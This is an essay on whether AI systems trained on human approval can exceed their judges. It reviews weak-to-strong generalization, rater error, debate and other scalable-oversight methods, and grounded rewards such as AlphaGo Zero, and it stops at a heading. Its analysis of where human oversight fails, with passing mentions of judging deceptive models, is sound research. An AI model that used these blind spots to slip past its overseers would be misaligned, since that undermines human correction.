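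Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. For models trained to follow instructions, the difference averaged 0.11 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small. The difference has grown in successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

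Binz and colleagues found that the trained models' top guesses were right less often than the base models'. Extra confidence alone can't explain this, because it would have left the top guesses unchanged. But approval can't be the whole explanation, because models trained to reason their way to correct answers fell behind by slightly more, at 0.14. Further training doesn't always make predictions worse. A model called Centaur, which learned from part of the same data, predicted people better than before, even on tasks it hadn't seen.

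Yuan and colleagues separate the effect of preferences from everything else that changes in later training. They trained models on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. One version learned from all the answers equally, while others gave more weight to the popular answers or to the unpopular ones. Favoring either kind made the model worse than the equal version at predicting new human answers, and so did randomly shuffling the weights among the answers.

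Any consistent preference among raters, even a sensible one, makes a model's output less representative of how people write. Suppose half of people answer a question in one sentence and half in a paragraph, and raters score paragraphs 1 point higher. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.5, a model that began with the human mix would write paragraphs 88% of the time. If raters preferred single sentences by the same margin, it would write those 88% of the time and be equally unrepresentative. Neither result shows that the model knows less about wings or ulcers.

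### When knowledge and values are harder to separate

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that learned about the world first and about people's preferences afterwards, as InstructGPT and DeepSeek R1 did. The second stage usually uses far less computation, so it isn't surprising that it leaves most of a model's knowledge in place.

Much more reward training could change what a model knows. It adjusts the same parameters that store what the model learned from text, and nothing in the method preserves facts that no longer help the model earn reward. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a long run could take it far from that point. The growing gap in the Qwen models is consistent with heavier training doing more damage, although newer models differ in many other ways. The reassuring results on small Llama models may therefore not hold for a system trained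 mostly on rewards.

Values could also enter during pretraining. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) want developers to deliberately instil values at this stage. They consider today's alignment superficial because it is added after the model has formed and is easy to get round. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator. The narrator might, for example, learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also explains stewardship. They hope this will make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

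Aydin and colleagues want this for safety, so that nobody can strip out a model's values and keep its abilities. It would also remove the best reply to the ceiling argument's third premise. They expect an existing model, already trained on human approval, to do the rewriting. If that model had learned to prefer the story of the rejoining air, it might put the story into every physics lesson, and a new model trained on those lessons would never read anything else. This would limit the knowledge of the new model, which would contain no correct account for anyone to recover.

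The proposal includes no experiments, and the teacher is meant to pass on everything it knows. Tying knowledge to values could even help if honesty were one of the values, because a model trained that way might have a smaller gap between what it knows and what it says. A teacher trained on approval would still be a risky choice, given what happened to the shopping assistant.

Something similar may already be happening by accident. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from AI-written text as one possible reason why different models give such similar answers. Chatbots' answers end up on web pages, which developers use to pretrain new models. An answer that one model learned but doesn't give could become rarer in the text that the next model learns from. The next model can still learn the correct account of lift as long as enough people keep writing it down.

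## Whether a system can surpass the people who judge it

Even if a model has the correct explanation of lift, approval training rewards it only when the judges prefer it. The second premise of the ceiling argument is that judges give low ratings to some truths, or can't tell them from errors. Judges do make mistakes, but whether a system that learns from them has to repeat those mistakes depends largely on whether the judges all make the same ones.

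### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose 11 raters choose between two answers, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. Their majority is right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six raters choose the wrong answer to the same question.

Now suppose the question is how a wing produces lift. Most raters learned at school the mistaken story that air split by the wing must rejoin behind it, so each has only a 40% chance of choosing the correct explanation. Their majority is right about 25% of the time, less often than a single rater. A panel of 101 such raters would be right only about 2% of the time, whereas 101 raters with a 70% chance each would almost never be wrong. Adding raters therefore corrects scattered mistakes but makes the majority less reliable when most raters share the same mistake.

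The raters' average accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake they make. Raters who average 70% might each have a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly. Or they might all know the answers to 70 questions in 100 and share a misconception about each of the other 30. Their majority would then be right on exactly 70 questions, however many raters voted.

Even scattered mistakes do harm if a model memorises them. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, trained small neural networks on data in which 40% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Accuracy on the training labels rose faster than accuracy on new examples, because the networks were learning the errors as well as the pattern. This gap disappeared when the labels were clean. A network design with less capacity to memorise did better on 93% of 30 datasets with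 corrupted labels, but had no reliable advantage with clean ones.

### Chess players who outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a model can average out the mistakes of the people it imitates. They trained small language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points higher should score about 95% against the weaker player.

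The models did this only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely option more strongly. Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the winning move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A model that imitates them exactly plays the winning move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation can't beat the best player, because the model's average result is just the average of the players' results. At a temperature close to zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote and always plays the most popular move, which here is the winning one.

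If five of the six mistaken players had made the same mistake, it would have won the vote, and the model would have made it every time. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the training games, since a vote can correct players' mistakes only when they make different ones.

These models imitated moves and received no ratings, but a reward model that learns from many raters also averages out their individual mistakes. This is one clear way for a system to outperform every one of its judges. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share, such as the one nearly all doctors made about ulcers in 1980.

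### Strong students with weak teachers

A student can also outdo a teacher by knowing things that the teacher doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human judge and a large model in the role of a system more capable than its judge. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
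2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the large student model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the teacher's labels. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and 90%, for a result of 0.5. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

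On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Changing the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost none of it when the teacher was among the weakest.

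Burns and colleagues also tried reward modelling, the task closest to approval training. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the team concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people unless researchers improved it. The result doesn't quite measure whether a system can surpass human judgement, because the "correct" labels were people's recorded preferences. Even a perfect score would only have meant matching human approval.

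Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the strong model learned in pretraining. It can already tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, so the teacher's labels mainly need to show it that this is the distinction to report. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically, assuming that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. If that is right, a weak teacher can get a strong model to report what it already knows but doesn't add to that knowledge.

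### When the gain disappears

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of such copying in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but the team could identify the peak only by using the correct labels.

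*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that theorists have given the student: early stopping, a greater capacity to represent the task, and stronger restrictions on how closely it can fit the labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that, in a simplified kind of network, the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. They also find that the student may not improve on its teacher at all, depending on when training stops and what the target is.

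A model may be more likely to copy human mistakes than a smaller model's. In the language tasks, larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' errors, possibly because one model's odd errors are hard for another to learn. But pretraining text is full of human errors, and a model that has read the story of the rejoining air thousands of times could easily learn to predict when a rater will prefer it. Burns and colleagues raise this problem, and add that their students had an unusual advantage because people had already written down much of the knowledge the tasks required. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to elicit.

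Later experiments have recovered much more of the gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic with two small Qwen models and a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

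The figure of 0.97 is less impressive as evidence about weak teaching than it looks. The student learned from weak labels, but the agents used scores based on the correct labels to guide their search for a method, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. People supervising a system on questions they couldn't answer would have no such scores.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested the methods on mathematics and code. The best one worked on both. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse there. When they applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute this to the weak preferences they obtained from the base model and suspect that they could have drawn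 out stronger ones. Both failures fit the view that a weak teacher can only bring out what its student already has.

A developer can also discard the labels most likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this with a second network, which predicts from the teacher model's internal state whether each label is correct. Student models that learned only from the trusted labels did almost as well as those that learned from the true labels, and could then teach still stronger students. Nobody can inspect a doctor's internal state this way. A developer could ask the doctor how confident she is, but most doctors in 1980 would have been confident that acid and stress caused ulcers.

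### Whether checking is easier than producing

Approval training rests on the hope that people can recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves. That hope is well founded for formal proofs. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes, even if the idea behind it is entirely new, because the computer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually much easier than proving it.

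Long-term advice is hard to check. Suppose a 30-year-old nurse asks an AI system whether she should retrain as a lawyer. The system can write a page of advice in seconds, but to check it, a rater would need to know how the next 30 years would go both if she followed it and if she didn't. Even after 30 years, only one of those careers would have happened. Yang and colleagues list dependence on context and on long-term consequences among the reasons that some tasks can't be checked automatically. Both also make the task hard for a human rater, who will probably judge whether the advice sounds sensible instead.

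Many tasks fall between these two, and the same gap in knowledge can make an error hard to fix and hard to notice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this with AI judges in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They put errors into good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect so that high interest rates caused inflation. They then asked a version of Google's Gemini to choose between a repaired answer and one that still contained the error.

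Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could also repair the error without a hint, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed one. It was therefore worse at judging repairs on the questions where it was also worse at making them, but it could still recognise many repairs it couldn't make unaided. The experiment used AI judges, so the figures may be quite different for people.

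Experts can sometimes check part of an answer when nobody can check all of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider a diagnosis that crosses several medical specialties. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with the patient but can rule out heart disease. If each question has K possible answers, and a randomly chosen specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, the AI system's accuracy is

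(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer. With four options and a q of 90%, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This works because a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one that the specialist ruled out, so a system that is wrong 30% of the time gets caught on 10% of the questions.

Ruling out a wrong answer provides less information than knowing the right one, so the developer in this example would need nearly four times as many judgements for the same precision. Yin and colleagues also used such judgements to improve an AI system, which makes the method relevant to training. No specialist has to know the whole answer, but each has to be right about their own field. If an expert on infections in 1980 had confidently ruled out infection as a cause of ulcers, the formula would have penalised a system that gave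 the right answer.

### Debate

*Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, AI systems help by attacking each other's answers:

1. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers to a question.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can respond to what the other has written.
3. A person or a weaker AI model reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
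4. If the developer is using debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

Debate relies on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A judge who knows nothing about flight can't assess a long explanation of lift, but she may be able to follow one debater's objection that the air flowing over a wing and the air flowing under it don't have to reach the back at the same time.

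Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the judging part of this process. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, taking three turns each. The judges weren't experts, and the team arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

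Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Consultancy more closely resembles ordinary approval training, in which a rater sees a system's output and nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in earlier consultancy trials, where the advisers were human, to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

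Debate helped, but the judges were still right only 57.6% of the time. The 507 human judgements were spread over five experiments, so that score comes from about 100 of them and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. It isn't clearly better than chance. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related fact that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

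Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The team also had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, a minority gave in to the majority more often when it was initially right than when it was initially wrong, so discussion can lead such a panel to agree on a wrong answer. In diverse panels, minorities gave in more often when they were initially wrong.

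According to Carro and colleagues, earlier trials found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that debate mostly passes on what the debaters already know.

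In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers cooperate rather than compete, working together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Judges' accuracy improved by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. In the wing example, the disagreement might reduce to whether the two streams reach the back of the wing together, which a judge could settle by watching film of smoke in a wind tunnel.

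### AI critics and combined judgement

In AI-assisted critique, one system writes an answer and another lists its possible flaws. Before rating the answer, the rater only has to check whether each flaw is real, rather than find the flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) produces rewards using a similar arrangement, in which a judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument.

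Help of this kind can also lead raters to adopt the AI's mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 AI safety questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or a plan was unsafe. Groups of three people voting without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

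People and the model often made different mistakes. Claude was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the human group was right on another 12.7% that Claude got wrong. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%. Mistakes were also less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two different models (0.60). People can therefore contribute something even when a model is slightly more accurate overall.

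The researchers tried two ways of helping people use their advantage. In one, Claude offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Claude's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. People did better on questions the model got right. But on the questions Claude got wrong, where human corrections would have been most useful, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and Gemini's help led to a similar fall.

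The comparison between helped and unhelped raters wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups may account for some of this. Still, when Claude's top answer to a question about deception was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from its list chose the right one. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 ways of deciding automatically whether to trust the person or the model. Even with the best rule for each, they averaged 0.3 points worse than relying on whichever of the two was better.

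These two methods don't represent every possible AI critic, but they show how assistance can turn random human error into shared error. When three people think separately, they may be wrong for different reasons, so a majority vote can correct some of their mistakes. The vote can't correct a mistake if the same persuasive suggestion has led all three to make it.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

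All these methods change what a judge can notice. Mahran (2026), in the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a mathematical theory of why that matters. Mahran groups together things that an evaluator can't tell apart. Everything in a group gets the same verdict, because the verdict can depend only on what the evaluator perceives.

If raters perceive no relevant difference between a true and a false explanation, no formula for turning their ratings into rewards can favour the true one. Similarly, if a doctor looks with the naked eye at two stomach samples, only one of which contains the bacterium that causes ulcers, they look identical, and she has to assess them alike whatever rule she uses. Cao's capacity bound limited how much information feedback can carry, whereas Mahran's theory concerns which distinctions it can carry at all.

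The theory is mainly about testing what AI systems can do. Its central result is that passing a judge's test shows that a system can make every distinction the judge can, but not how much more it can distinguish. Suppose a music teacher can't hear any difference smaller than a semitone and tests a pupil's hearing by ear. A pupil who can't tell C from C sharp will fail if the test includes both notes. A pupil who can hear much smaller differences will pass, but so will one whose hearing is only as good as the teacher's.

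This result counts against the strongest version of the ceiling argument. The teacher's hearing limits what she can certify, but it doesn't make her pupil's hearing worse. Likewise, a system can still give the true answer when its raters can't distinguish it from a false one. The danger is that nobody will know whether it has, because the raters can't see their own blind spots. If raters approve of 95% of a system's answers, the developer can't tell from that figure how many errors they missed because they were unable to notice them.

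A new evaluator helps a group distinguish more only if it can tell apart things that the others confuse. A second music teacher with the same hearing as the first adds nothing, but an electronic tuner can detect differences in pitch that both teachers miss. This fits the results on combined judgement, where adding people's judgements to a model's helped more than adding another model's.

The theory covers judges who either perceive a difference or don't, but real judges are rarely so clear-cut. Someone who perceives a difference only faintly may still be right slightly more often than not, and a majority vote among such judges can be more accurate than any one of them. A judge can also perceive a difference and still reach the wrong verdict. A doctor in 1980 could have seen bacteria under a microscope and dismissed them as harmless because she had the wrong theory of ulcers. Mahran's result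 would not have explained her mistake, since she could see the bacteria.

### How far better tools raise the ceiling

Better tools raise the limit on what a system can learn from human judgment, but don't remove it. Mahran allows the evaluator to be a person alone or a person with tools. A doctor with a microscope can tell apart samples that looked identical, and a rater who has read a good critique can tell apart two accounts of lift that seemed equally plausible. A system that learns from the better-equipped judge can be rewarded for truths that the unaided judge would have missed.

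The limit set by human approval depends on how capable the system is compared with its judges and their tools. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the system under oversight became stronger. Judges would need to keep getting better tools to maintain the same success rate as systems improve.

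Breaking a task into smaller pieces has a similar limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) uses the example of a researcher who must decide whether an AI agent is plotting against its developer. One of the smaller questions might be how relevant an experiment is, and experts could disagree about that too. Dividing the work still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. But if someone treats 20 judgements as independent when they all depend on one mistaken assumption, the combined conclusion will look far more certain than it is.

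*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: bias and sensitivity to context, conflicts over values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would otherwise have happened, and lack of expertise. An AI critic that finds the relevant line in a thousand pages saves attention, debaters can supply some expertise, and a diverse panel can offset some biases. But no critic can tell a nurse how her life would have gone had she become a lawyer, and a debate about what makes a good life may leave its judges as divided as before.

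The ulcer case shows that these tools need evidence the judge can check. Suppose two AI systems had debated the cause of ulcers before a doctor in 1980. If one had directed her to slides of infected stomach tissue, she could have looked at them through a microscope and begun to doubt what she had learned. Had nobody taken the samples, neither system could have shown her evidence favoring one theory over the other, and a more eloquent case for infection would have given her no better reason to believe it.

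## Whether rewards measured in the world remove the limit

Silver and Sutton propose removing the limit with grounded rewards, such as patients' recovery from ulcers, which would make the first premise of the ceiling argument false. Board games provide the clearest evidence that this can work.

### Go without human examples

In an account reprinted by History of Information, the AlphaGo team reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move.

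According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. A program that only copied experts would choose Move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, and one that followed the majority of them would never choose it. The essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such moves from self-play. It adds that AlphaGo might never have tried them in self-play, and then it wouldn't have learned that they were good.

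People can sometimes find rare moves. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo with a move that the DeepMind team also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues took away the expert games altogether. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, they describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned by repeating four steps:

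1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search explores the position 1,600 times, guided by the network, and produces better probabilities.
3. The program uses these to play a game against itself, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

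The fourth step reduces this penalty, plus a small term that discourages large parameters:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

No part of this calculation uses anyone's opinion of a move. Here z is the result for the player about to move (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player lost, the first part is 1.44. With an estimate of −0.8, it would have been 0.04. In the second part, π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. If the search gives a move 100% and the network gives it 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. Raising the network's figure to 50% cuts the penalty to about 0.7.

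After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design, trained on amateurs' games from an online Go server, correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within the first 24 hours of training. A judge who scored the two networks by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player.

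AlphaGo Zero's play did not move steadily away from human play as it got stronger. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then later played new variations more often. A larger version, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of professional moves.

| Program | Studied human games | Rewarded for winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained comparison | Yes | No | Lost to AlphaGo Zero after less than a day of the latter's training |
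| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Google DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero's method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Master is a more useful comparison for language models because, like them, it started from human data and then learned from a grounded reward. It still surpassed human players. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not fully explain the loss.

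None of the four programs learned from human ratings. The comparison shows the effect of removing human examples, which serve the same purpose as a language model's pretraining data. A direct test of the ceiling argument would require training a Go program on experts' opinions of each move and measuring how well it played.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

If experts could study enough examples, they might come to approve of moves they once would have marked down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play.

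The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that might underlie its plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI program could learn and use it. They then showed four of the world's top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts.

In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep playing on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices in positions like this got better at finding its moves.

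This suggests that judges can learn to appreciate a discovery once it has been made. A system trained on the grandmasters' approval might have received better ratings for AlphaZero's plans after the lessons than before. But the study involved only four people, and its second test removed any concept that another program couldn't learn, so we can't use it to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn. AlphaZero also had to find the plans before the grandmasters could learn them, and it did that by winning games.

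### Why Go is an unusually good case

In Go, the reward measures exactly what the system is meant to achieve. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems didn't progress from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems where the rewards seem ill-defined. They say this is partly why the field turned to human data.

AlphaGo Zero could also begin with random moves and lose millions of games of Go without harming anyone. No hospital would let a system start by treating patients at random, and because an ulcer takes weeks to heal, each result would come slowly.

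Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of the system's actions, and use it to plan. In their example, a health assistant predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep would change if it recommended a local gym. This would reduce the number of real trials needed, but the world model also has to learn from data. If hardly any of the ulcer patients in that data had taken antibiotics, the model would have little basis for predicting that antibiotics work.

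### New abilities or better odds

Pretraining gives a language model some chance of solving many problems before it receives any reward. Researchers therefore disagree about whether verifiable rewards teach the model new abilities or only make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

A common way to tell these apart is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

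1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After training with a verifiable reward, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never. With one attempt at each, its average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve the easy problem and has a 98% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 99%. The trained model still averages only 50%, so training has made it more reliable on a single attempt but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

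Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include it about 63% of the time. This matters less for proofs and programs, which are hard to get right by luck.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, saw this kind of narrowing on a small scale. They trained a small model on 37 of a larger model's successful attempts at various tasks, then trained a second version further on the small model's own successes. With one attempt at each of 18 hard tasks, the two versions scored about the same, at 31% and 28%. With three attempts, the first version solved ten tasks and the second solved seven. This is weak evidence about verifiable rewards, because the difference is only three tasks and a judge decided which attempts counted as successes. But it fits the reweighting formula from earlier, in which any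 reward shifts probability towards answers that already earn it.

#### When every attempt fails

A verifiable reward can also fail to teach a model anything. Yang and colleagues describe a widely used training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

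Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

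AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty because it played against itself. Every game had a winner, even when both sides played terribly, so there was always a success to learn from. Developers can try something similar with language models. Yang and colleagues describe systems in which one model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them, with the difficulty changing as the solver improves. But the tasks have to stay varied, solvable and relevant, and nothing guarantees that they will.

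Some of the best results have come from mathematics. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more while a program checked its work. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), verifiable rewards have since enabled agents to work through long tasks.

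On long tasks, a new ability becomes harder to distinguish from better odds of success. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 4% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but anyone using it would say it had learned to prove the theorem.

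Many language models that learn from verifiable rewards were also trained on human approval, including DeepSeek R1. When one of them proves a new theorem, that refutes the claim that any system trained on approval is limited to what people already know. It doesn't show that approval alone would have been enough, because the model may have learned what it needed from the proof checker's rewards.

### What an observation adds

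Li and Shi use information theory to explain why measurements can help where opinions can't. Suppose a model writes an answer and then reviews it. The review depends on the answer, and the answer depends on the question and on what the model has learned. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality then implies that

information about the truth in the review ≤ information about the truth in the model and the question

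Rereading therefore can't produce evidence that wasn't there to begin with. A test result can, because it also depends on how the world behaves.

For example, suppose an assistant knows nothing that favours either stress or infection as the cause of ulcers, so it gives each a 50% probability. It lacks one bit of information, and thinking longer won't supply any of it. A laboratory test that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. If the assistant ran five such tests with independent errors, the majority result would be right about 99% of the time.

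A human judge can do better than a model reviewing itself because she brings her own knowledge. But her verdict can't contain any evidence about ulcers beyond what she already had and what was in the answer.

This argument doesn't explain AlphaGo Zero's success. The rules of Go already determine which moves win, and AlphaGo Zero never received any fact about the world beyond them. Its gains over three days came from computation. Mathematics is similar, because the axioms determine which theorems follow, and a proof checker adds no information beyond them. Li and Shi accept that the inequality limits information rather than the quality of the work. Calculation alone can therefore make a system much better at Go or mathematics, but it can't determine whether a patient has an infection.

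#### Programs and slides

Li and Shi tested their idea on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, giving each method 20,000 tokens per task. With longer reasoning, the model solved 73.3% of the tasks, or 86.7% in a single run that left more room for thinking. Another method, which wrote many programs and used the real tests to pick the best, also reached 86.7%. When the model could see which tests its program failed and revise the program, it solved between 97.8% and 100%.

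The perfect score is less impressive than it seems because the feedback included the inputs that had caused a failure and the correct outputs, and the same tests then decided whether the program passed. The gap between 86.7% and 100% is also only two of the 15 tasks.

In a separate comparison, the model reviewed its program once, with or without test results. The number of tasks solved rose by three either way, from 10 to 13 without test results and from 11 to 14 with them, although the version without them used about two and a half times as many tokens. These figures each come from a single run, but they give no reason to think that a model's opinion of its own code is worthless.

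Measurement made more difference to visual work. An AI judge rated 14 of 15 scientific figures perfect from screenshots, but software that measured the position of every element found only 3 without defects. The screenshots had cut off anything that ran past the edge, and some overlaps were too small for the judge to notice. Slide layouts got worse when the model revised them using an AI reviewer's comments on screenshots, but revising them using the measurements removed about 73% of the defects.

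Li and Shi conclude that feedback helps only with problems the instrument can detect. For example, a program that checks code without running it won't find a bug that appears only when the code runs. The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence has weaknesses. The same software gave the feedback on slides and scored the results, and nobody tested whether people preferred the revised versions. An AI coding agent also did much of the study, including the writing, under the authors' direction.

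#### Evidence and reward

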